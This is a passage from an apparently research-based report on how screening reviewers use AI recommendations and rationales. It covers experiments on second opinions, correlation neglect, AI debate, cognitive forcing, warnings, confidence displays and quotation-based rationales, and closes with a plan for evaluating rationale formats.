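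The two workplace studies used an understandable algorithm and a feature list, while the analysts talked to an agent. No experiment here varied people's prior beliefs and the form of the explanation separately, so we cannot tell which mattered more.

The same explanation can also produce both responses. When college education appeared in the list, counsellors who kept the algorithm's rating became 0.17 points more confident on a five-point scale, and those who changed it became about 0.16 points less confident. An organisation that looked only at average confidence might conclude that the explanation had no effect.

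Suppose an explanation makes reviewers follow right and wrong pass-or-reject recommendations less often by the same amount. This resistance lowers their accuracy only if the AI is right more than half of the time, and the loss grows as AI systems improve. But some of Chan's loan officers who overrode the AI after learning that it penalised women or non-White borrowers were giving up expected repayment to avoid taking part in discrimination. Many of those decisions would count as errors if accuracy were measured by repayment.

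## Does it help to show people agents that disagree?

A reviewer with no firm opinion has little basis for questioning a convincing rationale. A system with several agents could help by showing her another agent's assessment of the case or its criticism of the first agent's argument. The table shows three ways to do this for the solar-powered refrigerator. One agent has already recommended rejection because the applicants give no unit cost and tested the refrigerator for only six weeks. All the texts are invented.

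| What the reviewer also sees | Example |
|---|---|
| An independent second opinion, from an agent that has not seen the first verdict | Pass. The applicants have a working prototype and address a real need. They can supply cost figures at the next stage. |
| A case for each side | For: the refrigerator ran for six weeks in a rural clinic, so it works outside a laboratory. Against: without a unit cost, nobody can tell whether clinics could afford it. |
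| A critic's attack on the first recommendation | The first agent objects that six weeks is too short a trial. The criteria require a working prototype and say nothing about how long a trial must last. |

When a second opinion differs from the first, the reviewer learns that the decision may be close. Seeing a case for each side lets her compare arguments, much as GPT-5's rationales did in the logic experiment by Cohen and colleagues. The critic's objection is the easiest to check, because the reviewer can look up what the criteria require.

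Agents can also vote or argue inside a system before it produces a single recommendation, but then the reviewer may never learn that they disagreed.

### Three opinions, or one opinion three times?

Suppose three agents each judge 70 per cent of applications correctly and the reviewer goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1 per cent. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. If the agents always make the same errors, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

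| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 78.4% | 70% |
| All three agree | 37% | 100% |
| Right when all three agree | 92.7% | 70% |
| Majority is right when they split two to one | 70% | – |

If three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right about 93 per cent of the time, while a two-to-one majority is no more reliable than a single agent. Seeing the split would then help the reviewer find the cases that need her attention. If the agents all make the same errors, their agreement adds nothing to a single agent's verdict, but she can't tell this from reading three paragraphs that agree. If she wrongly assumes independence, she will be 93 per cent sure of verdicts that are right only 70 per cent of the time.

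The organisation can spot shared errors more easily than she can. Independent agents of this quality would disagree in 63 per cent of cases, so if the agents hardly ever disagree, they are making the same errors.

Even independent agents do badly as a group on cases that each of them usually gets wrong. If each agent judges only 40 per cent of unconventional proposals correctly, for example, the majority judges 35 per cent of them correctly.

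Real agents probably fall between the two columns, because they read the same application and often run on the same model. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, for example, repeated runs of Anthropic's agent nearly always made the same choices. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that when people and machines rely on the same literature, their correlated errors are not independent confirmation.

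### When the AI repeats what the reviewer knows

An agent that agrees with the reviewer may only be repeating evidence she already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if the AI only repeats the doctor's judgement, the chance is still 6.5 per cent.

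People who treat repeated evidence as new evidence show what economists call correlation neglect. The same six researchers, most of them at MIT, analyse its effects in a later paper. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe a person and an AI who each hold a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Somebody who ignores the overlap decides by adding the two bodies of evidence together:

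combined evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

Here β is her trust in the AI. If β is 1, she gives its evidence full weight and counts every shared clue twice. Double counting makes her less accurate than she would be alone if the overlap is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI is weak enough. The table applies the formulas to a person who is right 76 per cent of the time when working alone, ignores the overlap and has a β of 1.

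| AI's accuracy alone | Person with AI, 10% overlap | Person with AI, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 78.5% | 75.1% |
| 76% | 83.0% | 76.6% |

An AI that is right 65 per cent of the time can still help the screener if it uses different information from hers. If 90 per cent of their information overlaps, it makes her slightly less accurate, though the formulas imply that at this level of trust the loss can't exceed about 1.4 percentage points.

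Counting shared evidence twice distorts a reviewer's confidence more than it reduces her accuracy. Suppose she and an equally good AI each reach the same answer with 76 per cent confidence. If she adds their evidence together as though none of it overlapped, she will be 91 per cent sure. If 90 per cent of it overlaps, she should be only 77 per cent sure. A reviewer who feels 91 per cent sure will probably not reread the application or refer it to a colleague.

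Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as proof of a diagnosis that is in fact wrong. WebWire's longer copy of the article overstates the model's result when it adds that, with strong correlation neglect and a lot of overlap, the team will do worse than either would alone. In the model, correlation neglect can make the team worse than the person or worse than the AI, but never worse than both.

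Kong and colleagues also looked for the effect in data from ChatBench, an experiment where people answered multiple-choice questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's response. Accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. The estimated overlap was only 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, and the data ruled out the possibility that people ignored it completely. Their main mistake was giving the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. They were right 85.1 per cent of the time with GPT-4o's help, compared with 88.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone.

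So the paper shows that double-counting could do harm, but not that it noticeably harmed these people. Overlap may be higher in screening, where the reviewer and the agents all read the same document. It is probably highest between two agents that run on the same model, although Kong and colleagues consider only one person and one AI.

An organisation could reduce the overlap by giving agents different evidence. For instance, one could read the application while another checks outside sources. In remarks published by MIT IDE, Alex Moehring, who co-wrote a paper on an experiment with radiologists, suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using.

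### A second opinion without reasons

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments, with 428, 516 and 336 people, on whether second opinions improve decisions made with AI. Participants read 20 film reviews and judged whether each was positive or negative. An AI gave its verdict on every review and got 15 right. Some participants also saw another person's verdict, without reasons.

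In the first experiment, second opinions made people follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy. In the second, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI, which made little difference. Two of the four groups with second opinions were less accurate than people who saw only the first AI's verdict.

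People followed the AI much less often when a second adviser disagreed with it, but agreement did not make them follow it more. The regression results from the first experiment imply that a typical participant followed the AI's correct verdicts 87 per cent of the time without a second opinion, and 67 per cent of the time when someone who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it. For incorrect verdicts, the figures were 79 and 55 per cent.

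Since the AI was right three times out of four, these figures imply that disagreement improves accuracy only if it is about 2.5 times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. An independent adviser would just meet this condition if they were right 75 per cent of the time, but not if they were right 70 per cent of the time.

Some of the second opinions were much worse than that. Lu and colleagues deliberately chose a few people who had agreed with the AI on only 30 per cent of the reviews. Given the AI's accuracy, those people could have been right on at most 55 per cent of them. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effects of indiscriminate dissent than about those of good second opinions.

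Participants could see the full text of each review, but they can't have read much of it. The 20 reviews contained nearly 6,000 words, and the median participant finished the whole first experiment in about three minutes. In the third experiment, people could request a second opinion. Those who did, and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI, followed fewer wrong verdicts without rejecting more right ones. This is promising, but people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in other ways.

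### Critics in group decisions

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a critic that gave reasons as well as a position. The researchers put 350 people into 120 small groups, which predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Every group saw the defendant's profile and a prediction from a conventional AI model. In some groups, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate. It opposed either the AI model's prediction or the majority of the group. It either asked three questions at the start or replied to people throughout.

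Only the version of the critic that opposed the AI and replied throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups that saw only the AI's prediction. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly 7 percentage points at most. It only just reached significance (p = 0.047) and was one of four comparisons, so it could be a fluke. The AI was also easy to argue against, because the researchers had trained it on biased data and it was right about only 56 per cent of these cases. Participants who worked with this critic gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and their group's teamwork, although their decisions were the most accurate.

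A larger effect appeared in a hiring task. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member had some information that the other two lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion without access to the candidates' records. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 per cent of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6 per cent of those without.

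This measure counts a group as correct only if its members are unanimous, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to be unanimous about any candidate. Part of the gain could therefore come from more agreement rather than better judgement. Córdova and colleagues also can't say how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the groups received the summaries and prompts as well. The experiment doesn't show whether a critic improves on a single adviser, because it compared these groups only with groups that had no AI.

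### Debates before a human judge

Researchers have studied debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the adviser. Participants saw the arguments but no source material.

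| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is less clear that debates helped more than a single adviser. The judges who read debates happened to start below 50 per cent, so even random switching would have raised their accuracy. The percentages correspond to 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With groups of this size, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the debate group's 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing.

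The single adviser was also weaker than a real screening system would be. Carro and colleagues assigned it the wrong answer as often as the right one and told it to persuade the judge either way, whereas one side of a debate always argues for the right answer. Beating this adviser does not show that a debate would beat an honest AI that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

Other experiments also favour debate over a single persuader. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that judges of every type it tested, including people, were more accurate after debates. According to Carro and colleagues, however, earlier results depended on whether the judge could read the source. Debate beat a single persuader when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, AI judges did not consistently do better with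 debate than by answering directly.

A reviewer with four minutes for a long proposal is between these situations, because she can open any page but can't read them all. A debate might help her more than it would if she were reviewing a short abstract.

### More text, false balance and shared mistakes

Each debate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues could run to 600 words, which would take most people about two and a half minutes to read. Reviewers in the MIT Solve experiment had only that long for each application. People may also doubt that the effort is worthwhile. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in group discussions. One participant preferred to decide without it if the outcome would be the same, "because it's better to use less energy".

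Giving each side equal space can also make a clear case look close. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a critic that always attacks its recommendation attacks a right answer nine times out of ten. Such a critic improves accuracy only if it lowers the share of wrong recommendations that people follow by more than nine times as much as it lowers the share of right ones. Critics therefore become harder to justify as the first agent improves, unless they can say that they found no serious objection.

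The debaters' confidence is a poor guide to which side is weaker. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) includes debates between a model and a copy of itself. Each side's chance of winning is then 50%, but both sides' confidence is higher than that.

Running every agent on the same model does the most harm to second opinions, because they are useful only if the agents make different errors. Assigning opposite sides guarantees disagreement even between copies of one model, so a debate can still bring out evidence that a single rationale would omit. But if the model misses the page where the applicants state their unit cost, both debaters will write that the application gives no unit cost and argue only about how much this matters.

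Carro and colleagues found some benefit from mixing models when AI systems were the judges. After discussing a debate, panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be due to chance. The judges on the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, which may have contributed to the improvement.

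Checking with an AI assistant can make people miss more errors. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people looked for mistakes in an AI's answers. People working alone caught 36.7 per cent of the mistakes, while people with an AI assistant caught 20.6 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the assistants helped people recognise right answers. One possible explanation for the missed mistakes is that the assistants often missed the same ones as the AI and people trusted their approval.

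### A comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compared the decisions of human screeners given rationales from a multi-agent system with those of screeners given rationales from a single model. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) did use several agents to write counterarguments for groups of people. For example, one agent summarised the majority's opinion, and another component removed repeated points. But it compared these groups with groups that had no AI.

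A single model can also present more than one side, as GPT-5 did for the logic questions. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), one system contrasted its recommendation with the choice people would probably make. An organisation may therefore not need separate agents to give reviewers opposing arguments.

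Researchers could test this by giving groups of screeners the same applications with a single rationale, arguments for both sides from one model, or arguments from separate agents. The texts would have to be equally long, because screeners with more to read have less time for the application. Another group could receive opinions from agents built on different models, to test whether independence improves people's decisions as much as expected from the arithmetic.

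## Which ways of presenting reasons help people catch errors?

An organisation that uses a single agent can still choose how to present the agent's reasons. It can hide the recommendation until the reviewer has decided for herself, replace the written reasons with a percentage, add a warning, or attach each reason to a quotation. Researchers have tested most of these designs on people, but few of the tasks closely resembled screening.

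### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is any design that interrupts quick acceptance of advice, for example by making people wait for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. It also suggested replacements, with figures for how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste.

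In the ordinary versions, the advice appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient and how they rated the system.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
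| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but on the meals that the AI got wrong, people still did far worse than those with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain on the meals it got wrong. If its effects stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy with a better AI that was right more than about 80 per cent of the time.

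People found the forcing versions more complex. They also wanted to use them slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so reviewers' satisfaction is a poor guide to which design helps them catch errors.

The three forcing versions did not differ significantly in their results, but they add different amounts of time to screening. A 30-second wait would add about 24 hours to MIT Solve's screening. Deciding first adds little work if the reviewer would have read the application anyway. A button takes almost no time to press, but some people won't press it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) found that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking seldom asked for advice when they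 had to request it.

The meal task resembles screening only loosely, since participants chose from about ten ingredients and could see the AI's mistake in the photograph. Results from other tasks are mixed. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who judged a classroom scenario first were less likely to copy a misleading recommendation, both in the teaching plan they chose and in the rationale they gave for it. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, deciding first made doctors defer less but did not significantly change their accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

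An organisation could also show the AI's findings without a recommendation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this on 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to call medical help or the police for people in a mental health crisis. This two-way choice is much closer to screening. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups call the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions remained as unbiased as they were without AI. But a flag that is easy to disregard may also help little when the AI is right.

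The 2024 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues varied the help from one question to the next. Participants chose exercises for fictional clients, and software decided whether to show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button for requesting help, or nothing, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and how much the person enjoyed thinking. In both experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who used the version designed for accuracy did better than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger one, the people who least enjoyed thinking were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the AI alone. The software had learned when to help from 142 earlier participants, whose answers the researchers could mark as right or wrong, and few organisations have such a record for screening decisions.

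### Answering the mistake a person is likely to make

A contrastive explanation gives reasons why one option is better than another that the person might prefer. One fictional client, aged 62, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommended pilates. The contrastive explanation was that pilates would do more for her flexibility, although resistance training might build more muscle. The ordinary explanation listed all the advantages of pilates and didn't mention resistance training.

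In a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 628 people chose among seven exercises for clients. Contrastive explanations did not help them catch more errors than ordinary explanations did. People followed 58 per cent of the AI's wrong recommendations with either kind, and their overall accuracy was 56 per cent with contrastive explanations and 58 per cent with ordinary ones.

Participants did learn more from the contrastive explanations. On later questions without AI, they were right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent after ordinary explanations and 32 per cent for people who had never had AI help. Those given contrastive explanations also felt freer to make their own choices.

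Another group chose first and then read the AI's argument that its option was better than theirs. Over-reliance was 59 per cent, so deciding first did not protect this group. These participants also felt less competent and less free than those who saw the contrast before choosing. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that criticism of a person's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of thinking about the question first. An organisation that asks reviewers to decide first should therefore be careful about letting an agent argue with their decisions.

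The experiment was a hard test for contrastive explanations because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative it argued against was wrong too. In a pass-or-reject decision, the alternative to a wrong recommendation is always right. But explaining why an application deserves "reject" rather than "pass" is similar to explaining why it deserves "reject". The researchers expect contrastive explanations to be most useful when there are many options, and people to learn less from them in hiring.

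### Warnings, highlighting and percentages

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to a written explanation. Its 400 participants each answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. Its advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

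One group saw the ordinary advice with its explanation. A second also saw a standing disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw coloured highlighting on the words that the model had been least likely to produce. The fourth read an argument that never stated its answer, so they had to work out which option it supported. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

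| | Ordinary advice | With disclaimer | With highlighting | Answer left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, which averaged 46 per cent after the advice. Highlighting and unstated answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but seem to have had the same effect on right advice. If they changed pass-or-reject decisions by the same amounts, highlighting would help only if the AI was right in fewer than 56 per cent of cases where the reviewer initially disagreed with it. For unstated answers, the limit would be about 70 per cent.

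The disclaimer was the only change that seemed to help in both rows, and it added hardly any time. Working out an unstated answer took much longer, especially for the jars. However, the disclaimer's effect was only just significant (p = 0.04), and it did not clearly help with the jars. Each participant saw it only four times, whereas a reviewer might see it on hundreds of applications. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, and *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions similar "alert fatigue" among physicians.

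Participants rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three changes. Highlighting also made it seem less accurate and left people less confident. The highlighting may have confused them, because a model can be uncertain about which word to use without being uncertain about the fact. For example, "cost" and "price" might be about equally likely as the next word even when the model has little uncertainty that the application gives neither.

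A percentage showing how certain an AI is takes less time to read than a paragraph of reasons. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared showing people the AI's certainty alone with adding written reasons, in an experiment that resembles screening more closely than most. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict on each and up to five minutes to decide whether to use it or do more research. Participants could click to open two documents that the AI had relied on. Everyone saw how certain the AI was. One group got no reasons, another read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's level of certainty.

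| | Certainty only | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (out of 7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

Reasons made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. People who were given reasons read less of the evidence and seem to have partly relied on the reasons instead, but they were not noticeably worse at spotting errors.

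The researchers deliberately chose claims for which the AI's certainty was unrelated to its accuracy. Participants still used 63 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and only 47 per cent of those with low certainty. A confidence figure can therefore influence people even when it is uninformative. Before showing one, an organisation should check that it is calibrated, meaning that the system is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. The confidence that a model reports may not be calibrated. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-5 often reported high confidence in wrong answers.

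### Reasons tied to quoted passages

A quotation can reduce the cost of checking by taking the reviewer straight to the relevant part of a long document. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2025), in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews*, built a system that does this for research papers. It splits each paper into overlapping passages of three to five sentences and converts them into vectors, as the résumé screener by Lo and colleagues does with an employer's documents. It then scores each passage against each criterion:

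score = similarity to the inclusion rule − similarity to the exclusion rule

The system also measures how clearly the passage matches one criterion better than the others. If-then rules combine the two results into a degree of support between 0 and 1. A language model reads the best passages and answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" for the criterion, with a confidence level from 0 to 100 and a short reason. The system saves the passages, scores and reasons so a reviewer can trace a decision back to the text.

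To decide whether a whole paper meets a criterion, the system combines the support from its passages:

support for the paper = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)…

Three passages with a support of 0.45 each give a paper a score of 1 − 0.55³, or 0.83. A paper can therefore score highly even if none of its passages is convincing alone. A reviewer who checks only one quotation may wrongly conclude that the system made a mistake.

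Mortezaagha and Rahgozar tested the system on 16 papers that all belonged in the review. The system judged that 12 to 14 of them met each criterion but that only eight met all four, so requiring all four would have excluded half of the relevant papers. The test included no irrelevant papers, so it can't show how many the system would wrongly accept. In a pilot, screening time fell from about 20 minutes to under one minute per paper. These results don't show whether the quotations helped anyone catch a mistake.

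Experiments with people offer some indirect support for quotations. In the fact-checking experiment, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside websites, only 10 to 28 per cent did so. This suggests putting the passage next to the reason. But every group in their experiment could open the documents, so the results don't show how much access to evidence improved decisions.

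Showing people only part of the evidence to make them think harder may be a mistake. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check the answers in both tasks, and they can also check some of the claims in a screening rationale.

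### Rewriting a rejection

Suppose an agent rejects the solar-powered refrigerator with this paragraph:

> The applicants address an important need, but their plans for affordability and maintenance remain underdeveloped. Evidence of effectiveness is limited, and the team has not yet shown the strategic vision needed to grow in this sector. The proposal is not ready for outside review.

The paragraph reads well but gives the reviewer almost nothing to look up. The next table shows it rewritten using MIT Solve's criteria. The quotations and confidence levels are invented.

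| Criterion | Quotation | Stated gap | Confidence that the gap exists | Can the reviewer check it in two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | "We ran one unit for six weeks in a rural clinic." | None | – | Yes, by reading the passage |
| Complete application | "Unit costs will be determined in a later phase." | No unit cost | 95% | Yes, by reading the passage and searching for "cost" and "price" |
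| Complete application | None found | Nothing on who pays for repairs | 70% | Partly: a search for "repair" or "maintenance" could miss other wording |
| Overall quality | "We ran one unit for six weeks in a rural clinic." | No test in other seasons | 85% | Partly: the passage covers one trial, but another page might describe a second |

The rewritten version leaves out "strategic vision" because none of the criteria include it and no passage supports the complaint. It also shows that the application meets the prototype criterion, which the original paragraph didn't mention.

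The reviewer can now confirm within two minutes that the applicants have a prototype and give no unit cost. She still has to judge whether the missing cost makes the application incomplete and whether a longer trial is necessary at this stage, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about both. The confidence levels don't settle these questions, because the agent can be 95 per cent sure that a cost is missing without being at all sure that this justifies rejection. If the agent gave only a single overall figure, such as "90 per cent confident: reject", the reviewer couldn't tell how sure it was of each.

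This format may draw more attention to small omissions, which are easy to document, than to an original idea that no single quotation captures. The table also may not reflect the system's actual reasons. For example, it would not show if the system had marked the proposal down for being short.

### Testing a rationale before using it

An organisation could use old applications to test whether a new format helps. It first needs a benchmark, such as the verdicts of a panel that has not seen the AI's recommendations. It should then pick a mixture of cases, including some that the AI wrongly rejected and some that it wrongly passed. The AI's real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

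For each application, a study should randomly assign reviewers to see no AI output, the AI's verdict alone, or the verdict with its rationale. Comparing the last two groups measures what the rationale adds. The group without AI shows which mistakes people would have made anyway. If reviewers could choose whether to see the rationale, careful reviewers might choose it more often, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

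The organisation can then classify every decision made with AI.

| AI recommends | Application deserves | If the reviewer passes it | If the reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | To pass | Correct | False negative; unproductive override |
| Pass | Rejection | False positive; over-reliance | Correct; productive override |
| Reject | To pass | Correct; productive override | False negative; over-reliance |
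| Reject | Rejection | False positive; unproductive override | Correct |

Counting overrides without checking whether they improved the results can mislead. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people changed 63 per cent of the recommendations they received, so they were not simply approving them, but their involvement made the results less accurate.

Another common measure is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". To measure it, the organisation would have to ask reviewers to decide before seeing the advice. That is a form of cognitive forcing, so the results might not apply when reviewers see the advice straight away.

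The test needs many wrong recommendations. Suppose reviewers accept 50 per cent of these when they see only a verdict, and the organisation wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent. By the usual formula, it needs about 385 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group. If the AI is wrong about one application in ten, a random selection of cases would require 3,850 decisions per group. If wrong recommendations make up a quarter of the test, 1,540 are enough, but the organisation would have to adjust the results to the AI's normal error rate before estimating reviewers' everyday accuracy. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same reviewer or about the same application are not independent.

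The organisation should also record how long each decision takes, whether the reviewer opens the quoted passages and how often she refers a case to a colleague. Reviewers may check a new format carefully at first and skim it later, so the organisation should repeat the test after a few months of use.
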